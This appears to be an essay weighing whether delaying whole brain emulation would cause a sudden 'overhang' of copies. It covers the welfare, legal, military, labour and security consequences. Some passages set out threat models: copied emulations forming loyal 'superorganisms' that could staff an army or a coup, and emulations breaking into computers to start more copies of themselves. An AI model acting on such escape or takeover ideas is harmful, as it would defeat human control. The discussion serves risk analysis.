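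The underlying techniques had little time to improve during the seven-month pause. The new rules also meant that some experiments had to wait until researchers had developed bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. Progress was soon rapid, and by 1978 scientists had made human insulin in bacteria. But recombinant DNA was only a couple of years old when the pause began, so the field would probably have grown quickly without one. AI Impacts notes that regulation later loosened but is still stricter than it was before 1974.

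The second, longer pause began in October 2014, when the US government stopped new funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or easier to spread among mammals. The NIH halted 21 projects but later made exceptions for ten. Reading and synthesising genes kept getting cheaper, and privately funded or foreign laboratories were free to continue.

The funding pause ended in December 2017, but no burst of experiments followed. The government required a special review of any project likely to create a more dangerous potential pandemic virus, and by early 2019 it had approved only two publicly known projects. Scientists had better tools than in 2014, but they had to wait for reviewers to approve their proposals before using them in such projects.

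Both pauses cast doubt on the premise that people would quickly use all the accumulated capacity, but they are imperfect models for emulation. Each virus experiment needs trained staff, a secure laboratory and months of work, whereas an operator with a working emulation could start another by copying it. A review like the one after 2017 would slow the operator only if it limited copies as well as new projects.

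### The dispute over pausing AI

AI researchers have had a similar argument about their own field. Those who worry about an overhang imagine a five-year ban on improving AI systems, during which chips keep getting better. When the ban ended, developers could immediately train much larger systems, and safety researchers would have less time with each new generation than if progress had been steady.

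In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Gan (2026) models this worry mathematically, using the period between AI that can do all software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually every mental task. In the model, this period takes 18 months at full speed, computing power doubles every six months, and quadrupling computing power doubles the speed of research. Suppose a laboratory pauses for a year at the start and then resumes with its usual half of the computers. According to Gan's equations, it would then finish the period in about 11 months instead of 18, so the 12-month pause would delay the end by only about five months.

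*Agreements Have a Clock*, also by Gan, applies the same reasoning to two countries that agree to pause when one is six months behind the other. If the country that is behind cheats on the first day, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits two years, it needs only 5.74 months, because it has many more chips by then. In Gan's example, inspections can keep both countries in the agreement for 18.9 months, or 31.8 months if inspection costs half as much. Either would be too short for the five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. These numbers come from an invented scenario and are not estimates of real countries, but waiting shortens the time needed to catch up whenever computing power keeps growing.

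The strongest reply, which the same model supports, is that more chips make faster progress possible but laboratories need not use them that way. After a year's pause, computing power has quadrupled, so the laboratory could repeat its original 18-month path with an eighth of its computers instead of half and use the spare ones for safety research. In one version of Gan's scenario, a laboratory does safety research first and then develops AI at the original pace. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value they would have received over five years. However, a laboratory with competitors might not go slowly unless a rule required it.

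AI Impacts gives other reasons to doubt that a pause would lead to catch-up. Governments rarely lift a ban completely, since the people who campaigned for it will usually campaign to extend it. A ban also drives away investors and talented staff, who may not return when it ends. And AI companies buy so many chips that pausing AI would slow progress in chips too. AI Impacts still considers an overhang plausible, but does not think people should treat it as the most likely outcome.

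Two studies from 2025 bear on this last reason. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) models the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Halving the growth of computing power in this model also halves the growth in task length, because researchers need computers to discover better algorithms. A slowdown in computing can therefore delay some abilities by years. If that is right, a pause that reduced chip purchases would leave AI behind its old trend for a long time. The model assumes that AI software cannot start improving quickly without more computers, which the paper acknowledges is debatable.

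*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that two innovations account for 88%, on a logarithmic scale, of the training efficiency gains it could attribute to specific innovations, and that both help more as training runs get larger. A pause in large training runs would therefore slow efficiency gains while it lasted. But if chips kept accumulating, the first large run afterwards would benefit from the extra hardware and from algorithms that work better at that size.

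### Where emulation differs from AI

A restriction on running emulations would take away almost none of the chip industry's customers, whereas pausing AI would take away its most important ones. The land speed record is a similar case. AI Impacts points out that very fast cars made up practically none of the market for jet engines, so the engines kept improving while nobody was breaking records. AI Impacts' argument about reduced demand therefore hardly applies to the computing power that emulations would use.

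Few people outside the field would pay to develop a brain model, and the small group who work on emulation might move to other jobs during a restriction. When the restriction ended, there might be plenty of chips but nobody with recent experience of using them for brain emulation. Restarting the field could take years. A jet-powered car took about five years to break the land speed record even after private buyers could get jet engines.

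A restriction on emulation might also coincide with a pause in AI, which would slow hardware growth only if it reduced demand for chips. Bradley and Saad describe a fictional future in which governments ban AI systems beyond a certain size after a series of disasters. People keep finding new uses for the permitted systems, so they would still need computers. Meanwhile, a company collects brain scans for years, and emulation becomes the most promising way around the ban.

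If a restriction ended before anyone had a working brain model, the worm would be the best guide, and operators might have to wait decades for an emulation they could run. If researchers had already tested a model on other mammals and had a usable human scan, operators could probably move faster than past technologies suggest. Brewers had to make every barrel after Prohibition, and engineers had to build a new kind of car after the wartime pause, but an operator with a working emulation and enough free chips could start a thousand copies the day the restriction ended.

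## Whether delay reduces or increases suffering

The welfare side of the overhang argument is that if an operator starts a thousand copies on one day and a fault in the brain model causes pain, all thousand will be in pain. People who favour waiting reply that nobody should run even one copy while such faults are likely and hard to notice.

### The case for waiting

Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) started much of the ethical discussion. Sandberg proposed a principle of analogy for virtual animals, which BioEdge describes as assuming that an emulated animal could have the mental properties of the real one and treating it accordingly. By this principle, if pinching a live mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching an emulated mouse's tail. In an interview for Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg said he expected no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way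 to prove it, so he favored caution.

Early scans of human brains might be flawed and produce brain-damaged emulations. Sandberg, quoted in MercatorNet, argued that if we may not pull the plug on a biological human in the same condition, we may not do it to the emulation either. Operators could then end up caring for many emulation "patients". Healthy emulations would be at risk too. *Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski 2022) quotes Sandberg's warning that anyone with access to the computer could erase or alter an emulation's mental states, or copy it without being detected.

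These are mainly reasons to treat emulations well once they exist. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the German philosopher of mind Thomas Metzinger wanted nobody to create them yet, and called for a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims at artificial consciousness or knowingly risks producing it. He fears an "explosion of negative phenomenology", a vast increase in conscious suffering. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, a critical summary of his paper, he regards the evolution of animals as the first such explosion. Machines could cause a second, which might be impossible to reverse and might include kinds of suffering that humans cannot imagine.

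Metzinger would allow the ban to be repealed before 2050 or extended beyond it, and he wants research during the ban to refine its terms. He does not expect conscious machines soon. But in the Sentience Institute's interview *Thomas Metzinger on a moratorium on artificial sentience development* (2022), he said he knew of at least four groups that would build one if they could. He also thought progress might be very slow for five decades and then accelerate suddenly when somebody combined results from different fields. Critics of a run restriction also worry about a sudden start, but Metzinger sees that possibility as a reason to have rules in place beforehand.

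Bradley and Saad reach a similar conclusion by asking what a developer would have to do to an emulation to make it safe. In their fictional future, the company that has been collecting brain scans combines those of thousands of volunteers into one human emulation, Emma. At first her thinking is incoherent. Engineers adjust her by trial and error for the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, part of which she spends in a state like dreaming or psychosis. Once she can think clearly, they test her values by tricking her into believing she has escaped. If she chooses wrongly, they erase her memory, change her and try again. They also induce fear and stress to discourage unwanted thoughts.

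Bradley and Saad find ten wrongs in how the company treats Emma. It creates her for its own purposes, destroys many of her copies and makes her suffer. It deceives, brainwashes, spies on and confines her, limits her abilities, exploits her labour and gives her no political voice. A developer would have to avoid or justify all ten, along with any harms that nobody has thought of. It could not simply skip the safety work, because an emulation with the wrong goals might endanger humans. Bradley and Saad conclude that developers should delay such systems until they have resolved these problems. They do not say that resolving them is impossible, or that Emma's treatment would be typical.

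A company might offer to compensate Emma for the harm with a great deal of pleasure. Bradley and Saad doubt that customers would pay extra for this, since most people buy cheap meat without asking whether the animal had a good life. Happiness given to a later copy also can't compensate an earlier one that the company deleted.

The argument would hold even if the brain model were perfect. Running emulations on a small scale for a long time might reveal unintended faults, but the company in the story knows what it is doing to Emma. More experience would not stop the company unless somebody had the power to do so.

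The story also shows how an overhang could add to suffering before an emulation goes on sale. One stage of testing takes ten million subjective years but just under two calendar years. If emulations can run at no more than about five times human speed, the company would need about a million of them running at once. With only 20, the same testing would take 100,000 years, so engineers would have to understand more and experiment less. Developers with plenty of spare chips could rely on trial and error instead.

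### What waiting could buy

The most obvious benefit of waiting would be a better science of consciousness. Metzinger told the Sentience Institute that we can decide whether a system is conscious only by applying a theory of consciousness, and that no current theory really works. Much of the relevant research uses living people and animals, so a restriction on running emulations would not stop it. But Metzinger said this 27 years after he helped found a scientific association for the subject, which suggests that another ten years might not be enough. AI systems may speed up the work, although the field seems to lack agreed tests more than it lacks theories.

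Sandberg thinks that reasoning alone will never settle whether software can suffer. He told Live Science that researchers might have to make a human emulation and ask whether it felt conscious or was in pain: "We have to build these systems." If he is right, restricting emulation runs would postpone the most useful evidence. But an accurate emulation would copy whatever makes people talk about their feelings, so it would probably report feelings whether or not it had any. Its reports would be more useful for finding faults. If a donor had never had chronic pain and the emulation complained of it constantly, something would be wrong with the scan or the brain model.

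Research on suffering is also risky, because someone who knew exactly what produces suffering in a computer could use that knowledge to cause it. Metzinger admits that his research programme might increase the danger in this way.

Waiting might also lead to kinder designs. According to *The problem of artificial suffering*, Metzinger names four conditions that a system must meet in order to suffer:

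1. It has conscious experiences.
2. It has a conscious model of itself, so that a pain can be its own pain.
3. Some of its states are negative, meaning that it wants them to end.
4. It cannot experience those states as mere representations inside itself, and so cannot step back from them.

If Metzinger is right, reliably removing any one of the four conditions would make suffering impossible. This is more promising for AI systems designed from scratch than for emulations. A faithful copy of a human brain would presumably meet all four conditions if it met the first, and an emulation without a self-model would be useless to anyone hoping to survive as an emulation. A reader of the summary similarly commented that an emulated mind should resemble the original person, so altering its code to rule out extreme suffering would be difficult.

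Sandberg's suggestions for emulated animals are more modest. Operators could give them virtual painkillers or leave out the systems that produce pain. Pharmacologists already know a good deal about how painkillers act on living brains, and programmers could prepare virtual versions without running a whole emulation. They could not be sure that these worked until they tried them, though, and an animal that feels no pain can still be frightened. A drug company testing a painkiller on emulated mice could not use either method, because the mice would have to feel pain. Removing pain might also change how an animal behaves. *On the ethics of constructing conscious AI* (2023) considers whether a system could keep pain's role in guiding behaviour without any suffering, and raises doubts that it could.

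People could most easily develop laws and institutions without running any emulations. *The Interests of Digital Minds* describes how Britain regulates experiments on living vertebrates and cephalopods such as octopuses. Every project needs a licence, and applicants must weigh its harms against its benefits. Each researcher and technician needs a personal licence, and each laboratory needs a licence and a body that reviews animal welfare. An emulated mouse is presumably not a living vertebrate in the legal sense, but a legislature could write similar rules for it before anybody made one. Sandberg (2015), in *How much should we care for virtual mice?*, called for an ethics of virtual laboratory animals along these lines.

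Chomanski uses a thought experiment to explain why institutions matter. A genie offers to let a frozen embryo grow into a child, but will also implant a device that lets one man, Balthasar, change the child's mood and personality or kill the child. Balthasar could accept without doing wrong if everyone in that world always acted justly, but accepting would be terrible if everyone were cruel. An emulation would be in the child's position, and the people in charge of it would be neither perfectly just nor wholly cruel, so much depends on the rules they face. Chomanski thinks several competing institutions would protect emulations better than one central authority, because an emulation is less vulnerable if it can get what it needs from many independent providers.

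A delay gives people time to build such institutions but does not ensure that they will. Metzinger, who belonged to a European Commission expert group on AI ethics from 2018 to 2020, says that many of its AI professors threatened not to sign the group's document if it mentioned superintelligence at all. The group's attitude to artificial consciousness was similar. It may be hard to get politicians to use a ten-year restriction to prepare for something that the restriction keeps them from seeing.

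### The overhang reply and the experts' view of a moratorium

The best evidence on how specialists weigh these considerations is a survey by Caviola and Saad, which also covered how fast a population of digital minds might grow. They asked participants whether a moratorium on creating digital minds until 2040 would be good or bad compared with no moratorium, and told them to ignore whether anyone could enforce it.

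Sixty-five of the 67 participants rated a moratorium on a scale from 1 (definitely bad) to 7 (definitely good). The median rating was 5, the mean was 5.1 and the most common was 6, and eight participants judged it bad.

The participants who favoured a moratorium mentioned better science, happier designs and stronger institutions. They also thought people would lose little by waiting, because they could go on using AI systems that are not conscious. Some hoped a moratorium would slow AI development in general and give safety researchers more time. Some worried that a fast-growing population of digital minds would compete with humans for energy and computing power.

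The overhang was one of the main arguments against a moratorium. Participants worried that its sudden release would come before institutions were ready, so the first mistakes would affect many more minds. A related argument was that a moratorium gives up the chance to experiment while the stakes are low. With a few early digital minds, engineers could learn what goes wrong, officials could try out rules, and the public could get used to the idea. Participants also feared a public backlash, secret projects with lower standards, and unrestricted progress in countries that did not take part. Some worried that a temporary moratorium would become permanent.

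Most of these specialists leaned towards a moratorium even though some participants raised the overhang argument, which is some evidence that the majority did not find it decisive. But the sample was probably skewed, and Caviola and Saad put more weight on the participants' reasons than on the averages.

The question also covered all digital minds, not just emulations, and most participants expected the first one to be a machine-learning system. They gave a median probability of 40% that somebody would create a digital mind by 2040, so a moratorium until then might well delay some digital minds. It would probably not delay human emulations, because even Schons's optimistic guess for the first one is the late 2040s. In that case, it would add nothing to an overhang. On the same guess, Metzinger's ban until 2050 might delay human emulations by two or three years, which would multiply the starting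 population by four to eight if capacity doubled every year. Emulated mice could arrive sooner, but participants were told to consider only minds with at least roughly as much capacity for welfare as a typical human.

Someone could therefore support both moratoriums and still oppose a restriction that delayed human emulation for ten years after it became possible.

### How much would waiting have to improve?

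An example with invented numbers shows what such a ten-year delay would have to achieve. Suppose the brain model may have a hidden fault that distresses every emulation from the day it starts. Nobody can recognise the fault until an emulation has run for two years, perhaps because the signs are very faint at first. Operators then repair every emulation at once. The expected harm up to that point is

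expected harm = *p* × *s* × *E*

where *p* is the probability that the fault exists, *s* is how bad it is to live with for a year, and *E* is the number of emulation-years that pass before anyone finds it. If *N* emulations start, their number doubles every year and the search takes *T* years, then

*E* = *N* × (2^*T* − 1) / ln 2

With no delay, 20 emulations start, and they run for a total of about 87 emulation-years before anyone finds the fault (20 × 3 / 0.69). After a ten-year binding delay in which capacity doubles every year, 20,480 start, and the total is about 89,000 emulation-years, or 1,024 times as many.

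Delay therefore lowers the expected harm in this phase only if it cuts the product of the fault's probability, its severity and the time needed to find it by a factor of more than 1,024. A shorter search helps slightly more than this rule implies, because the population grows during the search. Suppose ten years of research cuts the probability of a fault from 50% to 5%, halves its severity and reduces the search from two years to one. The expected harm for a given starting population falls 60-fold, which would be a remarkable success for any safety programme. But after a sudden release of 20,480 emulations, the expected harm would still be 17 times as great as if nobody had waited.

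The result depends heavily on how the delay ends.

| Situation | Emulations at the start | Emulation-years before anyone finds the fault |
|---|---|---|
| No delay | 20 | 87 |
| Ten-year delay, sudden release | 20,480 | 89,000 |
| Ten-year delay, little demand | 300 | 1,300 |
| Ten-year delay, slow release | 20 | 87 |
| Ten-year delay, researchers find the fault without runs | Any number | 0 |

If operators release emulations slowly, beginning with 20, the delay does no harm in this phase and any improvement is a gain. The research programme just described would reduce expected harm 60-fold. If there were enough chips for 20,480 emulations but demand for only 300, waiting would have to reduce the harm of the fault more than 15-fold. The same programme would easily be enough, as would one half as successful.

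Delay can prevent the harm entirely if researchers can find the fault without running a whole emulation, for instance by comparing the brain model with recordings from living animals. But when a sudden release makes a missed fault 1,024 times as harmful, delay reduces the expected harm only if the chance of finding the fault beforehand is above 99.9%. If capacity doubles every two years instead of every year, the multiplier is 32 and the required chance is about 97%, but few people would be even that confident of finding the fault in a brain model that nobody had ever run.

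The example also assumes that finding the fault takes the same time however many emulations are running. But finding some faults depends on the total amount of experience across all emulations. If doctors needed 87 emulation-years of records to notice a pattern, 20,480 emulations would supply them in a day and a half, and a sudden release would do no more harm than a gradual one. A large first population is so dangerous because of slow faults, such as an error in how synapses change over months.

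Repair may not be possible either. After two years, 80 emulations would be running in the first case and 81,920 in the second. If engineers could correct the brain model only for new emulations, the existing ones would become Sandberg's "patients". Operators might pause them until somebody found a cure, but Sandberg was unsure whether it would be acceptable to store damaged emulations and try to make a better version. Looking after 80 of them for as long as they wanted to live would be expensive, and looking after 81,920 might be more than any company could afford, even if the law required it.

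### Suffering avoided, good lives and bad habits

So far the example includes only the harm from one hidden fault. Emulations may also suffer from boredom, overwork or painful experiments, and finding the fault would not prevent this. Without a restriction, they would live through about 29,500 emulation-years in the first ten years. The restriction prevents whatever suffering of this kind those emulation-years would have contained.

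On the other side, a sudden release adds about 88,500 emulation-years lived with a possible fault, which is three times as many. Delay therefore reduces total suffering, even if nobody learns anything in the meantime, as long as the ordinary suffering in an emulation-year is more than three times the expected suffering from the fault, *p* × *s*. If there is a one in ten chance that the fault exists, ordinary life for an emulation has to be at least about a third as bad as living with the fault. This condition is much easier to meet than a 1,024-fold improvement.

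The length of the delay does not affect this threshold, because a longer delay increases both numbers in the same proportion. The threshold depends on how long the fault stays hidden relative to how fast the population grows. If the population doubles every year, a fault that takes six months to find lowers the threshold from 3 to 0.4, and one that takes five years raises it to 31. Critics of delay should therefore worry mostly about faults that take a long time to find, and supporters should worry mostly about ordinary mistreatment, which is what Bradley and Saad describe.

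If most emulations would have good lives, the 29,500 emulation-years are a loss. *The problem of artificial suffering* criticises Metzinger for hardly considering that machines might have a great many happy experiences, but it finds the risk of suffering much more worrying than briefly postponing happy experiences. The specialists in Caviola and Saad's survey disagreed about whether the welfare of digital minds would be positive or negative overall, but leaned slightly towards positive. They were thinking of machine-learning systems, however, and an emulated human might be easier to make happy or miserable because we already know what people like.

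How much the loss matters depends partly on who misses out. A dying woman whose brain is preserved may only have to wait ten years longer for her emulation to start, and she would not notice the wait. The extra copies that would have run in those ten years would never exist. Some philosophers think failing to create a happy person wrongs nobody, and they would not count the missing copies against the restriction. Others think preventing suffering is more urgent than creating happiness, and they would give the missing copies little weight. If a missing happy year counts as much as a year of suffering, the restriction needs a much stronger justification.

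The early years could also shape how people treat emulations later, and this effect might matter more than anything in the example. If bad customs from the first ten years lasted another five, with the population still doubling every year, they would affect about 916,000 more emulation-years. That is ten times the number that pass after a sudden release before anyone finds the hidden fault.

It is unclear whether waiting would lead to better customs. Bradley and Saad point out that while useful emulations are still far off, nobody has a financial reason to ignore their interests, so people can judge more fairly how to treat them. A legislature could use that time to pass laws before an industry existed to oppose them. Once companies depend on cheap emulated workers, they will resist giving those workers rights. Participants in the survey expected this kind of resistance and also mentioned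 factory farming, which many people condemn while continuing to buy its products.

But meeting a few emulations might make people care about them. Participants listed direct contact with digital minds that seem sentient as one reason the public might support protecting them, and a strict restriction would prevent that contact. Even ten years after the first digital mind, they expected the typical citizen to underestimate the welfare capacity of digital minds considerably, with a median answer of 2 on a scale where 4 is about right. Their median forecasts were that half of citizens would then favour basic protection from harm and 30% would favour civil rights. Emulated humans might fare better, since they would have human memories and perhaps living relatives to speak up for them.

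Bradley and Saad's story gives little reason for optimism about how people would use extra time. Emma arrives in 2080, a little over forty years after governments banned larger AI models. By then, advances in consciousness science strongly suggest that a perfect emulation would have experiences like a human's. But most people ignore or reject the idea because they expect emulations to be useful, and the employees who object tend to leave the company.

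## Whether a sudden population of emulations would be more dangerous

The fifth premise of the overhang argument is also about human safety. Copied workers or soldiers could endanger humans even if none of them were conscious. In the earlier example, though, 640 emulations are running in year ten with or without a ten-year restriction. A danger therefore counts against the restriction only if it is worse when the population jumps from 0 to 640 in a day than when it grows from 20 to 640 over ten years.

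### Time for institutions to adapt

Of all the dangers, the legal one depends most clearly on how fast the population grows. If one of 300 copies commits fraud, a court would have to decide whether to worry about the other 299, who have the same character but have done nothing. Legislatures would have to decide whether copies should vote, when their owner can make more of them the week before an election. The Observer Research Foundation (2026), an Indian think tank, warns that accountability becomes hard to assign once identical minds run on many computers. With gradual growth, judges would hear the first such cases while only a few dozen emulations existed, so a bad ruling would do limited damage. After a sudden release, the first ruling might apply to hundreds or thousands.

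In *Why early singularities are softer*, Sandberg worried that most societies would be unprepared for a sudden breakthrough after years of disappointment. He also doubted that anyone would pay to maintain elaborate protections against something that seemed unlikely. The end of a ban need not come as a surprise, but officials would still have had no small cases to learn from.

Gradual growth might also be too fast for institutions. Econlib (2008) quotes Hanson's estimate that if emulation sped up the economy as much as farming and industry once did, the world economy, which then doubled about every 15 years, would double every week to every month. Even if the change were as gradual, in relative terms, as the Industrial Revolution, the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first clear signs, and might grow a million-fold in the two years after that. No parliament could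 keep up with this, however few emulations there were at the start. But the economy could grow that fast only if emulations were cheap and people could build computers for them within weeks. If the number of emulations can only double every year or two, a gradual start gives institutions a real advantage.

### The first operator

Whoever owned the only working emulation would gain much more from it if they also had the chips to run thousands of copies. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, feared that one country's economy might grow so much faster than the rest that the country could disarm its rivals. Countries with stricter rules might abandon those rules to avoid falling behind.

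An overhang would make a monopoly more powerful, but it might make one less likely. If emulation begins when a single emulation fills one of the world's largest computers, very few organisations can run an emulation. After ten more years of progress in chips, many could, and they could all prepare for the end of the restriction. A lone leader is more likely if one group keeps its brain model secret or breaks the ban. In the example, an operator that secretly used 1% of the world's chips in year eight would have 320 emulations, while rivals that obeyed the ban would have none.

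Even a few emulations would create some military dangers. The Observer Research Foundation warns that emulations in military systems could make decisions faster than humans, which would raise the risk of escalation and make it harder to tell who was responsible. An emulated officer running at five times human speed could do an hour's thinking in twelve minutes, which might matter in a crisis. A government would need only one such officer, so a slow start would not remove the danger.

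### Many copies of one person

Shulman was mainly concerned with what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would accept deletion for the sake of the group's aims. An operator could build one roughly like this:

1. Choose a productive person who does not mind deletion as long as other copies carry on.
2. Test many copies in staged situations, and inspect their software, to find out where their loyalties lie.
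3. Save a copy with the right loyalties at a moment when it is rested and alert.
4. Start a fresh copy from that saved state for each task, and delete it before experience can change its values.

The operator could staff an army, a police force and a civil service this way, all with the same loyalties. Volunteers might not be hard to find. In a 2009 survey that Shulman cites, more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that people survive if a machine destroys their body and builds an identical one elsewhere.

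Shulman also thought such a group might be more willing to go to war. Ordinary people would regard losing 90% of their population to retaliation as a catastrophe, even if their first strike had destroyed the enemy completely. But a superorganism could replace its lost copies once it had built new hardware, and its members already accept deletion as part of daily life.

Hanson was not convinced. In *Shulman On Superorgs*, on Overcoming Bias, he pointed out that people in a team or a firm share values much more closely than people in a nation, which suggests that shared values are hard to maintain on a large scale. If every copy restarts from the same saved state, the group also loses what each copy learned on its job, and there may be no easy way to merge those lessons into one mind. He thought contracts and property rights could provide most of the benefits of cooperation more easily, but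 he accepted that copies trained for the same job would coordinate a little better than strangers.

Hanson's objections are strongest for an economy, where groups have to keep learning for years, and weaker for a coup, because the plotters would need to stay loyal for only a few days.

A sudden start would increase the number of copies that could plot together before anyone had experience of supervising them. But Shulman's evolutionary argument does not require a sudden start. He expected self-sacrificing groups of emulations to win by outbidding others for computing power, which they could do just as well in a population that grew slowly. He also thought such groups could do good, for example by helping two hostile governments enforce a treaty. The governments could use joint teams of inspectors, each copied from someone its own side trusted, and reset them afterwards so that they took no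 secrets home.

Emulations would also depend heavily on humans at first. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* observes that if emulations all lived in a few giant cities, a few large bombs could kill them all. Emulations would also need a lot of electricity, and humans could cut the supply as long as they controlled the power stations.

### Jobs and wages

Hanson told Gizmodo how competition would set wages once people could build computers for emulations quickly. For each type of job,

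wage = cost of the hardware + (cost of training ÷ number of trained copies)

With thousands of copies, the training cost per copy is tiny, so the wage depends on the cost of hardware. By the earlier estimate, hardware would take 14 to 20 years to become cheap enough for emulations to compete with a senior professional, so a gradual start would give workers more than a decade's warning.

A long restriction could remove that warning. The table assumes that everything except permission is ready at 2026 prices, and that a dollar buys 30% more computing each year.

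| Binding delay | Cost of an hour of emulated thought at the start | Effect on a professional paid $200 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | $8,000 to $40,000 | Competition arrives 14 to 20 years later |
| 10 years | $580 to $2,900 | Competition arrives 4 to 10 years later |
| 25 years | $11 to $57 | Competition begins immediately |

The 25-year restriction makes the loss more abrupt, but it also protects the professional's income for an extra 5 to 11 years. Whether workers would be worse off depends on whether they used those years to save and retrain.

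The number of chips would limit the damage at first. If 1% of the world's chips were available and capacity had doubled every two years, about 116,000 emulations could start after 25 years. Shulman's method of restarting rested copies might let them work without breaks. At five times human speed, they could then do the work of about 2.4 million people on 40-hour weeks. That could ruin a few professions but not the whole labour market. If emulated work were that profitable, though, operators would soon outbid other users for more chips.

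In The World Transformed, Hanson advised diversifying, because wages might suddenly fall while returns on capital and property rose. Scientific American gives a less optimistic view of living on investments, since much cleverer emulations could probably find a way to take that income too. That danger would exist however slowly the number of emulations had grown. A slow start would help mainly by giving people without savings more time to save, or to vote for a welfare system that would support them.

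### Faster research on AI

Emulated scientists could speed up work on de novo AI, meaning AI that people design or train instead of copying from a brain. But ten times as many researchers do not make ten times as much progress. One reason is what Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* calls the "stepping on toes effect", in which additional researchers working in parallel contribute less and less.

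Suppose that quadrupling the number of emulated researchers only doubles their output. With no restriction, the population in the example grows from 20 to 640 over ten years, doing research throughout. If a restriction prevents that research and 640 emulations then start simultaneously, they will take about three and a half years to make up the missed work. They would need just under two years if every researcher added the same amount.

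At any given time, emulations would have done less AI research in total in a world with the restriction than in a world without it. The restriction delays the danger from this research, though the rate of research then rises more suddenly. A few hundred emulations would also add little to a field that already employs many thousands of people. The increase would be alarming only if the emulations were exceptionally good researchers or the overhang was very large.

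### Whether thieves could take the chips

Eckersley and Sandberg thought the risk depended heavily on whether people can enforce ownership of processor time. If they can, somebody has to pay for the chips each copy runs on, so the population cannot outgrow what owners are willing to spend. If processor time is easy to steal, that limit disappears. Anyone with a copy of an emulation, or the emulation itself, could break into other people's computers and start more copies, which could then help with further break-ins.

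With more chips, a thief could start more emulations. In the example, someone who seized 1% of the world's chips could start 20 emulations in year zero and 640 in year ten. The year-ten number would be the same with or without a restriction, but without one, security staff would have had ten years to learn to recognize a stolen emulation on their machines.

The hardware estimates of 2026 make such theft look harder than it may have seemed in 2014. Because an emulation's chips have to be close together, nobody could assemble one from hijacked laptops around the world. A thief would need about 20,000 H100s at or near one site, and the owner would soon notice the loss. The more plausible culprits are a government that seizes a data centre, or employees who already control one. Better emulation software would weaken this protection. If an emulation needed only 200 chips, a thief could hide it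 in a large data centre, and many more organisations would own enough chips to be worth stealing from.

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Peter Eckersley, August 4, 2015* (2015), Eckersley argued that engineers would have to rebuild computer hardware from the ground up to make it truly secure. Processors leak information through their timing, power use and radio emissions. Computers also contain many smaller computers whose designs date from the 1980s and 1990s and have never been rigorously re-engineered to resist modern attacks. He added that companies reward AI researchers for being first, not for security. By 2026 both attackers and defenders were using AI to search software for flaws, so security depends largely on whether owners can repair a flaw before somebody exploits it. In *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion of the 2014 paper, one participant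 thought a highly capable AI would find it relatively easy to hack or enslave an emulation.

Open Philanthropy's notes also raise the question of whether identical systems are safer than varied ones. A single well-funded design can be very hard to break into, but anyone who succeeds can then break into every system that uses it. Thousands of copies of one person would have the same weakness, because a lie that fooled one copy would probably fool the rest.

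A restriction would give engineers time to make hardware more secure, and AI companies have their own reasons to fund that work. If secure hardware became standard during the delay, a sudden release of emulations could be safer than an early, gradual start on insecure machines.

Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively supported open research on the assumption that operators could secure the computers that run emulations. If computers are deeply and unavoidably insecure, they thought, openness may make emulation more dangerous. Eckersley's remarks a year later suggest that secure computers would require hardware that did not yet exist. The paper's reasoning therefore favours securing the computers before anyone publishes a complete brain model. If such a model were already public when a restriction on emulation ended, many groups could start emulations on the same day. No single group would have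 a monopoly, but the sudden increase in the number of emulations would be larger.

### If de novo AI arrives first

All these dangers look different if AI can already do what emulations would do. Hanson told The World Transformed that emulation would probably be the route to broadly capable AI. By late 2026 most people who study the question expected such AI to come first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* finds essentially no overlap between forecasts for human-level AI and forecasts for human emulation. It forecasts human-level AI within 20 years and probably within 5 to 10. Participants in Caviola and Saad's survey gave similar reasons for expecting emulation to come in the distant future or after human-level AI, if at all. One cited past projects, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project, that failed to meet their ambitious goals.

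If AI systems came first, emulations would add little to the dangers that already existed. The 640 emulations in the example would use 12.8 million H100-equivalents. By the memo's figures, those chips could instead run between 800,000 and 1.6 million copies of a leading AI model. A general, an employer or a thief with that many chips would nearly always get more from the AI. AI systems would also have affected wages and AI research before the first emulation started, and governments would have had to deal with large numbers of identical digital workers. This is the best objection to the human-safety half of the fifth premise. It is a much weaker objection to the welfare half, because emulations with no economic importance could still suffer.

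Advanced AI could also complete the science that emulation lacks. The memo's author thinks emulation could arrive several years after human-level AI, but probably not after only several months. Even a superintelligent AI would have to wait for technicians to prepare, slice and scan a brain, for neurons to mature in the laboratory, and for researchers to test the methods on mice. By then, the world would have built an enormous number of chips for AI, and the same AI might write far more efficient emulation software. A large population of emulations could therefore start at once even if nobody had restricted emulation.

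A ban until 2050 looks nearly harmless now because Schons's guess implies that it would delay emulation by only two or three years. If AI completed the missing science by 2036, the same ban would delay emulation by 14 years. With computing capacity doubling every two years, the starting population would then be 128 times as large as it would have been without the ban.

A larger population of emulations would still have little power over humans as long as better AI was also running. The main exception is a world that has banned advanced AI but kept its chips. Emulations might then be the most capable digital workers anyone could legally run, and the chips that once ran AI would be available to run them. The older fears about wages, armies and monopolies would apply again, and suddenly releasing many emulations could be very dangerous.

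### The loss of help with AI safety

Apart from any overhang, some people oppose delay because they think emulations could help humans make AI safe, and that a restriction might prevent this until it was too late. According to IEET's *Whole Brain Emulation as a Building Block for AGI*, Shulman and Anna Salamon argued that humanity might have better odds of a good outcome if emulation came before human-level AI. Sandberg thought in 2010 that emulations would be easier than AI to make docile or friendly. Schons began working on emulation mainly because he hoped it would make AI share human values, but he has become less certain of this because AI is advancing so quickly.

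The complaint that a restriction would deprive safety researchers of help from emulations would apply even if chips stopped improving on the day the restriction began. It depends on whether the restriction holds back emulations before advanced AI arrives, not on how many start when it ends. Suppose emulation becomes possible in 2045 and a restriction lasts until 2055. Safety researchers would lose five years of help before human-level AI if it arrives in 2050, but none if it arrives in 2035.

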